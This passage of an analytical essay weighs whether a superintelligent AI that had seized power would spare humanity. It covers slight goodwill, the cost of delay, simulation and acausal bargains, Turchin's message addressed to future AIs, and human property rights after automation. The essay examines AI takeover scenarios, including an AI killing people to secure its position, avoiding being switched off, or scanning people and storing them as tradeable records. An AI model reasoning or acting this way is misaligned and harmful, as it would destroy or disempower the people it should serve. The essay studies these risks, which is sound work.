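Most of the energy saving comes from giving up the planet. Moving everyone into shelters and growing their food under cover would free more than 99.9 per cent of the energy without uploading anyone. Making food in factories could save much of the rest. (No real food supply would be as efficient as the third row assumes, and that row also leaves out heating and lighting.) After that, uploading would cut energy use by at most another factor of five. If an upload needed a 500-watt chip, it would use five times as much power as a body, though still much less than the 10,000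 watts of sunlight needed to grow a person's crops. Saving energy is therefore a weak reason to upload people.

These are also shares of a single star. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about what people could expect from an AI that cares about them only slightly, estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, that is 4 × 10^20 stars. In the discussion under his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that giving people an entire star in the long run would be negligible.

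### Why delay costs more than energy

The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so an AI that sets out later will reach fewer of them. This is the main loss from postponing growth to rescue, house or scan people first, and it is enormous in absolute terms. *Astronomical Waste*, a philosophy paper on the effects of slow technological progress, argues that each year's delay in settling space prevents a vast number of lives worth living. But a year is a tiny part of the time available, and the paper concludes that utilitarians should care more about making space settlement safe than about making it fast.

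Greenblatt estimates that a delay of up to a year would lose well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. A billionth of four billion galaxies is four galaxies, or about 400 billion stars. Even if the true loss were a thousand times smaller, it would be about 400 million stars, while one star could house everyone.

The AI would have to slow its expansion for only part of the rescue. Greenblatt imagines it building at full speed until it has enough factories to make shelters. It would then make them, hold back its most destructive projects while people moved in, and finish its expansion afterwards. He allows a month or less of delay for this. Keeping the Earth habitable would take longer, because the AI would have to do more of its building in space, but he still expects a delay of less than three years and probably less than one. Christiano's guess for keeping the planet livable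 was closer to a month than a year. He added that people who expect AI to grow explosively fast should think in hours or days.

Uploading might not shorten the delay much. The AI would still have to find and scan everyone before its industry killed them, and in the discussion Greenblatt calls this delay comparable to the delay for shelters. That is hard to reconcile with his estimate that uploads might take only a trillionth of the AI's resources. If a year's delay loses a billionth of those resources, a trillionth allows a delay of about nine hours. A billionth is his upper limit for the loss, so a trillionth might allow a few days, but scanning eight billion people in that time would still be remarkable. The difference in resources between keeping people as uploads and keeping their bodies alive is probably smaller than his ranking suggests.

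An AI that only wanted humanity to exist could avoid almost all the delay. The discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the possibility that a stingy superintelligence would skip the scans and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs playing the first generation of adults. This would preserve the species but kill everyone now alive, so goodwill would save those people only if it were directed at them in particular.

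### The billionaire and the $77

In Yudkowsky's comparison, Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, has $170 billion but won't send you $77 just because he is rich. He could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky argues that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault handed out his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion gifts. He could do far more than two billion things with $77, so any particular one would be unlikely.

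This is a good reply to the people it was aimed at, who expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is large. It doesn't refute Christiano, whose argument assumes that the superintelligence has a slight preference for people's survival.

Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, or about 0.06 per cent of his fortune. That is over a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth. Divided among everyone alive, the money would come to about a cent each. An earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates as the example, with the concession that he gives a great deal to charity but for purposes of his own. An AI might be just as generous without spending anything on people.

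Another reader pointed out that people would be asking to keep what they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking for a gift. Most billionaires would not demolish a stranger's house to gain $77. But they hold back because they think the stranger has a claim to the house, which an indifferent AI would not recognise.

### How likely is a slight preference?

Christiano's main evidence that AIs might care a little about people is that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, including creatures that can do nothing for them. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on this. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less kindness. If an AI's preferences have many parts, there are many chances for one of them to be kind, and a preference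 that small would rarely hurt the AI's performance enough for training to remove it. Developers also train AIs on human writing and reward them for seeming considerate. Christiano could see the chance that an AI would care a little being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

He took one counterargument seriously. People evolved to be kind while they were not smart enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, but developers keep training an AI after it becomes smart. If kindness often led to worse results in training, a smart enough AI might lose it.

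Soares answered that an AI might care about people in a way that does them no good. He said that if $5 would give all fish what they want, he might pay it, but he would rather spend the money on turning fish into creatures that understand friendship. Similarly, people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI that preserved humanity in the same way would produce something that only resembled humanity. A reader of Greenblatt's notes compared this to satisfying the wish for a pet with a plush toy. Another reader listed slight preferences that could be fatal, such as a wish to make the Earth as law-abiding as possible, or to fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant.

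Christiano replied that kind people usually ask the creatures they are trying to help about a plan, and try something else if the creatures hate it. This partly persuaded Soares, who became more willing to believe that an AI would keep people and warp them instead of killing them. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

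The preference also has to grow with the AI's wealth. A reader of Redwood Research sketched an AI that loses one point for each person killed and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. It would give up at most eight million stars to save eight billion people. If uploading everyone took a trillionth of the 4 × 10^20 stars within reach, which is 400 million stars, this AI would let them all die.

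As in his reply about the peaches and apples, Greenblatt is picturing an AI that would set aside a billionth of its resources for people however rich it became. One critic thought this very unlikely in an advanced mind, because it resembles the human habit of ignoring how large a number is. Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. But he doubts that all advanced minds would be like that, and says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The example is reasonable, but human restraint has never been tested on that scale.

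### When a little goodwill would fail

Some AIs would lose a lot from even a short delay. Suppose an AI discounts the future at five per cent a year, as an investor might. Waiting a month would lose it about 0.4 per cent of everything it values, so its goodwill would have to be worth one part in 250 instead of one in a billion. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less dangerous in one respect, because they have less to gain from a takeover whose benefits may take years to arrive, and more reason to accept a deal from people now.

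Competition between AIs could also put an AI that delays at a disadvantage. If two equal AIs each double their industry every month and one pauses for a month to build shelters, it will be half the size of its rival when it resumes. Its share of their combined industry will have fallen from a half to a third, so it may lose a war. If both waited, they would lose almost nothing, so the problem is a failure to cooperate rather than a real shortage. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

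An AI with a little goodwill towards people might also never get round to acting on it. You might be willing to pay a cent a year to preserve a rare beetle, but you are unlikely to send the money, because arranging the payment is more trouble than it's worth. Greenblatt says that people and organisations almost never pursue such small goals well, though an AI already running a huge industrial project might find it easier to fit them in.

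Goodwill that extends to other animals would be harder to satisfy. One of Greenblatt's readers noted that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as about people would have far more creatures to save, many of which can't live outside their ecosystems. Sheltering or uploading eight billion humans wouldn't be enough for such an AI.

A faint preference would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover. An AI that isn't yet secure may find that a pandemic improves its odds of success, and a preference worth a billionth of its resources won't outweigh even a small improvement. Greenblatt notes that human coups often kill few people. A reader replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, and an AI may not. Once the AI is secure, the danger from people is easier to manage. Soares had said that killing people would be simpler than watching them forever, but Shulman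 answered that even several superintelligent guards per person would use few resources compared with the person's body.

### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20 per cent chance that impatience, competition or neglect would stop it from acting on this motive. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. The odds improve a little because the AI might not want to expand quickly, or might care much more about people than this. He gives a 30 per cent chance that it would devote over a thousandth of its resources to them. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

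He then adds about four percentage points of extinction risk from AIs that actively want to kill or remake people, and about five from the takeover, bringing the chance of extinction to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. That adds another quarter of humanity to the expected deaths, for a total of about half.

The 85 per cent includes AIs that expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to compensate them for keeping people alive, so these odds don't measure goodwill alone. In the discussion, Greenblatt gives separate, slightly more pessimistic figures, including about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. If the same 20 per cent failure rate applies, goodwill alone would save people from industrial growth only about 28 per cent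 of the time, so most of his optimism depends on AIs expecting compensation.

The reader of Redwood Research who proposed the points system gave even lower odds, putting only one per cent on an AI caring about people because of its training. He reasoned that getting an AI to care about humans for their own sake would take a lot of successful alignment work, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Christiano has replied to this kind of argument that humans evolved kindness without any effort to produce it. None of these numbers comes from a measurement, and a person could reasonably hold any of them.

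### An AI that is fully benevolent

If the developers instead succeed and the superintelligence wants above all to do good, people's upkeep would be no obstacle, and the AI might upload or augment them for their own benefit. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes benefits beyond the freedom from hunger, illness and pain that Hanson expected for uploads. The software could make it impossible for one upload to hit another, and uploads could visit outer space or eat whatever they liked without harm. But people uploaded by a benevolent AI would be safe only if it stayed benevolent, because whoever runs the virtual world has almost unlimited control over the people in it and could program it so that nobody inside could ever change who was in charge.

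But some kinds of benevolence would give the AI little reason to help existing people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. If the energy that supports a person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life if it went to them. Digital minds might also enjoy their lives more, because engineers could design them without the human imbalance between pain and pleasure. Evolution probably made our pains stronger than our pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having young, while no single meal improves those chances by nearly as much.

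An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible would prefer purpose-built minds to uploads, for much the same reason that a profit-seeking AI would prefer purpose-built workers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that changing human feelings radically enough to reach that goal may cost more than designing a new mind, and could destroy the person's identity. A human brain also uses a lot of tissue for functions such as detailed vision, which an upload would inherit. These functions add little to how aware a mind is or how much it matters, and people who are blind are no less conscious than anyone else.

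An AI that counted all possible lives equally would also not wait to scan anyone. At Greenblatt's upper limit, a month's pause loses about 33 billion stars. If each could support just one happy mind, the pause would forgo four times as many lives as there are people to save. Shulman and Bostrom, who favour a compromise, accept that simple utilitarianism leads to this conclusion. It implies that once such minds exist, we should give them everything and let humanity perish when people are no longer useful.

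One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", a slogan Shulman and Bostrom take from the philosopher Jan Narveson. On this view, the AI owes nothing to minds that don't exist yet. It would have no reason to replace people, but it would have reason to upload those who wanted it, since a faster upload could fit many more years of experience into a calendar year. However, a strict version of this view also implies that nobody today has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, which few people accept.

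It also stops protecting people as soon as someone creates the new minds, because those minds are then existing people with claims of their own. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income divided so that everyone benefits equally, where money that would keep a human alive for a day goes to a digital mind that can live on it for a year.

Reserving a fixed share for humans would solve this problem. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to the new minds with giving them 99.99 per cent and leaving humans 0.01 per cent. The second policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the first by a utilitarian's standards. It may also be over 90 per cent as good as owning everything by ordinary human standards, because 0.01 per cent of four billion galaxies is about five million stars for each person alive today. Existing people would be safe with an AI that cares about them as individuals,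 pays attention to how they want to live, and keeps their share intact after happier minds come along. Even if it cared only slightly, they would be better off than with an AI that had unlimited concern for welfare in general. The slight kindness that Christiano describes is of the safer type, since it is concern for whatever weak creatures happen to exist.

### Living well on a permanently small share

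*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that slightly caring AIs would probably keep people in comfort but never give them more than a tiny share of the universe. Its author expects AIs trained on human writing to care about us at least as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most people wouldn't want that civilisation to die out if saving it took very few resources and carried no risk. A superintelligence would know how to give people the best lives possible with whatever matter it had set aside for them, so it would have no reason to give them bad ones. It would also have no use for human labour, so it would gain nothing by treating people the way farmers treat chickens.

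People would get only a small share because the AI would have better uses for everything else. In the reader's example above, the AI gets 1,000 points from using a star itself and only 10 from letting people use it. If it had enough stars to save people, it would give them what they needed to live and keep the rest.

Such a share could still be very large by present standards. If people received one star and divided its energy equally, each would have more than a quarter of the sunlight that now reaches the whole Earth. That could power about two million billion human brains, so each person would have enough energy to augment themselves beyond recognition. Their share would limit them only in comparison with the AIs, or after a very long time. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that nobody could grow into a mind as powerful as the strongest AIs using the matter around one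 star. After the stars burn out, a small reserve would support fewer and shorter lives than a large one. People in this future might be uploaded and hugely improved, but have no influence over anything outside their own allotment.

A commenter on the essay calls this balance fragile, because slightly less goodwill would mean extinction and slightly more would mean sharing power. But the range in between may be wide. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people could keep them alive. One that cared a million times more, and was willing to devote a thousandth, would still have 99.9 per cent for itself.

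The author concludes that humanity should wait before building such an AI. At a billionth of the reachable universe a year, a thousand years of delay would lose people at most a millionth of it, while handing the universe to AIs that care only slightly about people would lose them nearly all of it. This argument is strong for anyone who cares mainly about humanity's long future, but much weaker for people who hope that AI will extend their own lives, since almost none of them would survive a thousand-year wait.

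## The view that others would pay for people to be kept

An AI that cared nothing for people and had no use for their work might still keep them if it expected someone else to reward it for doing so. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research mention aliens, acausal trading partners, and simulators who might be watching the AI as possible sources of such a reward. Keeping people takes so few resources that rewards from a tiny fraction of these agents would be enough. But nobody knows whether any of them exist, and those offering a reward might want something other than living people.

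### Aliens the AI might meet

An AI spreading through space may meet an alien civilisation. The aliens would control stars that the AI could get only by trading or fighting, so it would gain from having something to sell. Turchin (2021) suggests in *Message to Any Future AI* that the AI could sell information about humans, or sell the humans themselves to a kinder AI.

*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* similarly argues that an AI that expects to meet fast-expanding alien civilisations may have reason not to destroy humanity immediately, though this depends on how it makes decisions under uncertainty. Even Soares thinks an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later meets aliens who want to buy the scans. Friendly aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live.

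One of Greenblatt's readers put the chance that dealings with aliens would save people at only 5 to 10 per cent. He argued that general kindness would not be enough, because the aliens would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

### Simulators who might be testing it

An AI might also suspect that its world is a computer simulation, run by someone who wants to see how it behaves. Turchin expects most advanced AIs to go through such tests, because their builders will want to know whether they are safe. He puts the chance that an AI is in a simulation at 50 per cent or more, the chance that such a simulation is a test at 10 per cent, and the chance that such a test is about how the AI treats its creators at 10 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a half a per cent chance that the AI is in a test of this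 kind. Treating people well would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, so by his figures the AI would get back 5,000 times what it used.

Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft, objected that an AI might care only about the real world. Such an AI should act as if its world were real, because nothing it did in a simulation would matter to it. Turchin replied that aliens could be watching in the real world too, and that builders might release only the AIs that pass.

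Payment outside the simulation would answer Hobson more directly. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humans ever build a friendly superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they should simulate many societies that are about to build AI. If an AI seized power in one of these simulations but permanently bound itself not to harm people, and left them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the humans running the simulation would give it ten real planets. The AI would have to bind itself before it was smart enough to check whether its world was real. A young AI in the real world couldn't tell the difference either, so it would have the same reason to spare people.

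The prizes depend on how the AI treats people. The last column of the table below gives the minimum probability the AI must assign to being in a simulation for each choice to be worthwhile, if it values all planets equally.

| What the AI does | Prize if simulated | Loss if real | Pays if the chance of simulation is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves people free on Earth | 10 planets | 1 planet | 1 in 11 |
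| Kills people but runs them as uploads | 2 planets | Very little | Almost zero |
| Stores scans and never runs them | None offered | Very little | Never |

If the chance is above one in nine, the AI also gains more by leaving people on Earth than by uploading them. These figures leave out delay, which Matolcsi thinks could lose an impatient AI up to a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe per year. He believes enough people would contribute to a larger prize to cover that loss.

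He would also offer up to ten more planets for improvements to life on Earth, such as a pleasant virtual afterlife for people who agree to be uploaded. An AI hoping for this bonus would have an economic reason to upload willing people, even though it had no use for their work.

### Bargains without contact

In an acausal trade, the two sides never communicate. Suppose humans control one region of the universe, and an AI that wants only paperclips controls another region too far away to signal. The humans would give up ten planets to save one planet of people, and the AI would give up one planet to get ten planets of paperclips. Each side studies minds like the other's well enough to predict what the other would do. The humans make paperclips only if they predict that the AI will spare people, and the AI spares people because it predicts that the humans will act this way.

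Matolcsi sees his simulations as a version of this trade. The offer might come from humans in other branches of reality. Such branches exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, which holds that every possible outcome of a random event happens in some branch. In some of them, people might have built a friendly AI.

Soares doubts that enough of these lucky branches would exist. If humanity's survival depended on 75 coin flips all going its way, only one branch in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, would survive. For each surviving branch, there would be about a hundred times as many doomed branches as stars within reach, so the survivors couldn't buy even one star for each doomed branch if they spent everything. He chose 75 because the trade breaks down at roughly that number, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

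Matolcsi thinks the odds are much better than that, especially if the branches split decades or centuries ago, when small accidents could still change who was born. In the discussion, Soares agrees that 50 years would allow many such changes, but he argues that people in those branches would have a huge number of lost worlds to rescue and less reason to favour ours.

### Turchin's message to future AIs

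Turchin wrote his message for an AI to read early in its rise, when people could still threaten it and it might kill them to be safe. Most of his roughly 40 arguments resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists makes belief worthwhile. He wants to persuade the AI that, from its own point of view,

value of passing a test + value of keeping a bargain + other uses for people > danger from people + value of their atoms and living space

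Several of his arguments concern other uses for people. For example, an AI might want to simulate human history to learn what kinds of alien AI it is likely to meet, which would be harder if it had killed the people who remember that history. It might also discover a use for people that it is too young to think of now. Since killing people can't be undone, sparing them leaves the AI free to change its mind.

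He also argues that human consciousness might matter to the AI in some way nobody yet understands. An upload might not be conscious, so the AI should keep some biological people. He thinks a chance of about one in a thousand would be enough for this argument to work. This is one of the few economic arguments for leaving people as they are, since any change to their brains might destroy whatever makes them valuable.

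Turchin points out that trying to kill everyone would provoke resistance and make it more likely that someone switched the AI off. The AI could instead sell people treatments for ageing until it was too strong for them to harm.

Turchin estimates that a message like his has about a 1 per cent chance of making a dangerous AI safer. Parts of the message are very hard to take seriously, such as his claims that he may be the only conscious person in the world or a messenger from the owners of the simulation. He says he is making such claims first so that nobody else can use them to manipulate an AI.

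### A two per cent chance

In an online exchange about these arguments, one defender gives a young AI a 10 per cent chance of being in a simulation and a separate 10 per cent chance of meeting aliens. In each case, the defender guesses, there is one chance in ten that preserving people would make a difference to the AI's survival. The total is

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02

So the AI could avoid about a 2 per cent risk of losing everything. The defender compares this with a space station of 1,000 cubic kilometres, which would give each person 125 cubic metres, about the size of a small flat. Its volume would be a billionth of the Earth's. Turchin allows ten tonnes of station per person, which in total is about one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass.

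The AI would probably lose more from the delay than from using the materials, perhaps up to a billionth of all its future resources. Two per cent of those resources is still 20 million times as much. The AI would still gain by building the station even if the 10 per cent chances were all a thousand times too high.

The argument is weakest in assuming that preserving people could only help the AI. A simulator might be testing how efficiently the AI pursues its goals, and would then penalize it for sparing anyone. If this test and a test of kindness have the same probability and the same stakes, their effects cancel out, however large or small those are. Turchin would reply that an uncertain AI should avoid doing anything it can't undo. That is a good reason not to rush into killing people, but a much weaker one if the AI can keep enough information to bring them back.

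### Paying for records instead of lives

A critic in the same exchange argued that an AI would lose little by wiping people out if it first recorded their genomes and the connections in their brains.

If one person's brain data takes about 10^15 bytes, it would fill fifty 20-terabyte hard drives, together weighing about 35 kilograms. Storing the data for eight billion people, 8 × 10^24 bytes, would take about 280 million tonnes of today's drives, compared with 80 billion tonnes for Turchin's space station. An AI could store the data far more compactly. Turchin suggests that a few milligrams of advanced material could hold exabytes. At one exabyte (10^18 bytes) per milligram, storage for everyone's data would weigh eight kilograms. Cold storage would use almost no power, while a running upload needs constant electricity.

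The defender replied that scanning brains would take a lot of resources for a young AI, which might therefore keep people alive until later, when it had less use for their atoms. The critic answered that the AI could use few resources to freeze or chemically preserve the brains, then scan them later. Turchin similarly asks, as a last resort, that an AI that must kill people freeze or scan their brains first.

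Storage also suits a sale to aliens. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, since a closer one would already have reached Earth. If it and the AI set out at the same time and both travelled at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after 50 million years. A stored scan could show the aliens what people were like in our time much better than a population that had been changing ever since. But aliens who were only curious might be satisfied with scans of a few thousand people, which would give the AI no reason to save the rest.

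Kind aliens might also accept scans, because they could run the scanned people themselves. The AI would treat these people as goods to store and trade, so they would remain left behind until a buyer arrived, and would never wake up if none came.

Simulators testing whether an AI harms its creators would be more likely to insist on living people. Humans like Matolcsi certainly would, since he offers five times as much for people living freely on Earth as for running uploads. The defender in the online exchange wants humanity to announce in advance that an AI that only freezes everyone doesn't count as friendly. That condition would make sense for any payer who wants to save lives, because an AI that expects the same reward for records will choose records.

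An AI that doesn't know what its future customers will want might keep people alive in case some would pay for them. If keeping people alive takes a billionth of the AI's total resources more than storing them, a one-in-a-million chance of a customer who would pay the equivalent of a hundredth of that total for living people would be worth ten times as much. Storage is the better choice only if the AI is very confident that nobody will pay extra for living people, or if it ignores chances this small.

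### Why nobody might pay

Payers might have better uses for their resources. Soares suggests that humans who had succeeded with AI might get more good from their planets by using them at home. Matolcsi replies that only a few people need to disagree, and says he himself intends to pay.

Some of Matolcsi's readers doubt that anyone can make such a promise now. One compared it to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. He thinks the adult might keep the promise if it were for only a hundred-millionth of the fortune. That is plausible for someone who still cares about the promise, but someone who valued every planet equally could find ten planets a lot to give away.

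The AI might also ignore payers who have never shown that they exist. Matolcsi accepts this possibility, noting that some politically shrewd people would never take an argument about simulations seriously. Ignoring such payers would also protect the AI from fraud, since anyone could exploit it if it rewarded everyone who claimed to speak for the owners of the universe. Turchin's claims about himself show how easy that would be. Soares adds that a superintelligence could probably tell when it had reached the real world, because no simulation would contain nearly as much computing power. Matolcsi's plan therefore works only if the AI commits itself while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation.

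By the same reasoning, an agent who wanted to threaten those who care about people could also pay an AI to mistreat people.

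## The view that people could buy their own upgrade

People might also pay for their own survival. Someone with nothing to offer an employer can still be a customer, and an AI that wants money, land or shares has a reason to sell uploading or augmentation to anyone who can afford it. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson compares living among far more capable robots with choosing a country to retire in. Pensioners have few skills to offer the locals, so they mostly need the locals to obey laws that protect pensioners' savings.

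### A peaceful retirement

Barnett, who expects wages to eventually fall below subsistence, thinks a future like this is the most likely one. In an online discussion, he predicted that people would become economically obsolete without being massacred, and would have time to "secure a comfortable retirement, and/or join the AIs via mind uploading". He thinks artificial minds and people who upgrade their own minds, rather than biological humans, will probably hold most of the wealth and political power, and that the law will change fundamentally to include them. Another participant asked whether people who only consume are really trading. Barnett replied that people can trade anything they own, including property and welfare payments.

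In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) list brain augmentation, uploading and age reversal among the goods that a fully automated economy may sell. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers and wants full automation as soon as possible.

If a scan costs an AI $120,000 and a customer pays $200,000 for it, the AI makes $80,000, whether or not the customer ever works again. The earlier comparisons between an improved person and a new machine don't apply, because the customer is paying for the improvement.

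But an AI economy wouldn't need human customers. A mining company could sell steel to a robot maker and take mining robots as payment, and both could keep growing without selling anything to a person. People could therefore buy upgrades only as long as they owned something AIs wanted.

### Growing richer with a shrinking share

Suppose people's assets return 15 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 20 per cent. (Both numbers are invented.) After 20 years their assets have multiplied about 16-fold and the economy about 38-fold. Their share of the economy has changed by a factor of

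(1.15 ÷ 1.20)^20 ≈ 0.43

So they are 16 times richer, but their share is only 43 per cent of what it was. This assumes they reinvest everything. If they live on their assets, their share shrinks faster.

| What owners do with the 15% return | Assets after 20 years | Share, compared with the start | Assets after 100 years | Share, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinvest all of it | 16 times | 43% | 1.2 million times | 1.4% |
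| Spend a third of it | 6.7 times | 18% | 14,000 times | 0.02% |

The shrinking share hardly matters for most purchases, because factories can make more medicine or computers when demand rises. But if the supply of land and energy is fixed, how much of them people can buy depends on how much other bidders have. If land always takes the same fraction of income, its price will rise 38-fold in those 20 years, and assets that have grown 16-fold will buy only 43 per cent as much land as before.

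The fraction could also rise from about 5 per cent today. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, Trammell and Patel expect it to stay low for a long time, then approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. If it rose to 50 per cent during the 20 years, the same assets would buy about 4 per cent as much land as before.

Uploading doesn't remove this problem, because an upload needs energy every year. Suppose an upload has $1 million and costs $10,000 a year to run. If that cost stayed the same, a 15 per cent return would cover it 15 times over. But if the cost rose by 20 per cent a year along with the economy, the money would run out after about 39 years, and no sum would be large enough to last forever. More efficient hardware would make the money last longer, perhaps much longer.

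People who already own land are better placed, because they don't have to outbid anyone for it. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Someone who kept that land could grow food on it no matter how rich the AIs became, or sell part of it to pay for a scan. But a property tax based on the land's market value could force the owner to sell the rest.

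### Why owners might not keep up

One critic of the retirement plan thinks human owners would lose their position the way Europe's landed aristocracy did, even if every law protecting them survived. The aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution owning most of the capital and controlling politics. Within 100 to 200 years it had become a minor force, in many countries without being overthrown.

The aristocrats' wealth was in farmland, while the fastest growth was in factories and railways. Landlords knew what a field could yield but not what a factory on the same field would earn, so they charged industrialists too little rent. Successful industrialists reinvested their profits and needed few outside investors. AIs that founded new industries would have the same advantages over people who owned shares in old ones.

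Buying a little of everything would help, but an index fund holds established companies, and much of the growth in a changing economy comes from new ones, which ordinary savers already have trouble investing in. Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now.

The critic adds that even small losses compound. If 1 per cent of ownership passes to newcomers each time the economy doubles, the original owners' share halves after 69 doublings. That isn't much of a threat, because the remaining half would be worth about 3 × 10^20 times what they started with. But if the owners lost half their share with every doubling, they would never get any richer, and the critic suspects that established owners today capture less than half of the value that growth creates.

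The critic concedes that many aristocrats' descendants are better off than their ancestors, since a minor rich family today has antibiotics and air travel. This is a fair reason to think people could lose most of their economic power and still live well. The comparison is less reassuring if land becomes scarce, because industrialists never needed the fields that fed the aristocrats.

Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could also help small investors keep up by letting banks invest deposits more freely and making it easier for young firms to sell shares to the public. These measures would narrow the gap between 15 and 20 per cent for ordinary savers, but AIs might still save more of their income than people do. *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, predicts that AIs allowed to own property would earn the best returns and end up with all the capital, even if they respected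 human property.

Owning a company is also different from controlling it. Shareholders today rarely know much about how a company works, and someone with shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. If the managers were AIs that thought faster than the shareholders and knew far more, people might lose any real control long before their share of ownership became small.

### Would AIs respect human property?

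In *Dos Capital*, Yudkowsky says that relying on human property law to restrain a superintelligence is like writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs would have selfish reasons to respect such claims if they could own property themselves. He points out that the other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of private and state wealth. He thinks they don't mainly because every other state would then worry about being next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. AIs that robbed people would create the same fear among themselves.

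In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could steal only from owners who produce nothing, so a working AI would have no reason to worry. Assadi replied that today's best AI will eventually be obsolete too, and will want to keep what it has saved. If AIs could avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves forever, he asked, why couldn't people do the same? Filan thought AIs would be much easier to upgrade, because engineers can inspect their workings and keep records of their training. Assadi answered that an upload should have similar advantages.

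This makes uploading attractive to people who want to remain useful, but uploading might not keep them useful, because an upload would still have the structure of a brain.

The larger weakness in Assadi's argument is that AIs may settle on a rule that only biological humans lose their property, which wouldn't threaten any AI, however obsolete it became. *Dos Capital* predicts that AIs will agree on something like this if people don't lose their wealth quickly enough by other means, and notes that stronger groups have often treated rich but powerless minorities this way. Assadi replies that most divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that people and AIs will have spent years working in the same organisations. He compares AIs and people to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon although it is far better organised. But the ice cream seller is protected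 by police and courts that Amazon doesn't control. An upload might be safer than a biological owner, because a rule against uploads would be harder to write without including some AIs.

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to ignore the others, or if AIs cooperate so well that they don't need property. He also discusses Tasmania, where nineteenth-century British settlers took everything from a people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities to negotiate with. He expects AIs to be most dangerous if a powerful AI society meets humanity suddenly, and safer if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually. He thinks there is only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI will improve itself explosively without new chips.

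*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, also recommends letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. Goldstein and Salib argue that under present law, people and AIs each do best by disabling the other first, but that small, repeated trades would give both a reason to keep the peace. Assadi notes that their version assumes AIs will want to buy human labour, which his does not, so his is more relevant to a superintelligence. But letting AIs own property would also let them accumulate it, so a measure that might protect people's assets could also make their share decline faster.

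### People who own nothing

According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent own no shares. About half the wealth of the poorer half of the country is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house is of no use to an economy of robots and data centres. These people could buy an upgrade only if someone gave them the money.

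Governments might have plenty of money to distribute. Barnett and colleagues calculate that if full automation made the American economy ten times larger and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. For roughly 270 million adults, that would take about $40 trillion a year, which is most of what the federal government would collect if its revenue of around $5 trillion rose tenfold. The figure is only an illustration and not a worked-out policy. Also, $150,000 might not buy enough land and energy, though most people could probably live very well on it at first.

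Barnett and colleagues think voters would get payments of this kind. In developed countries, social spending has grown from less than a tenth of national income in the early twentieth century to 15 to 35 per cent now. They also argue that rich people have less political influence than many believe, since otherwise they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago. Their model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens can draw pensions of at least $5,700 a month.

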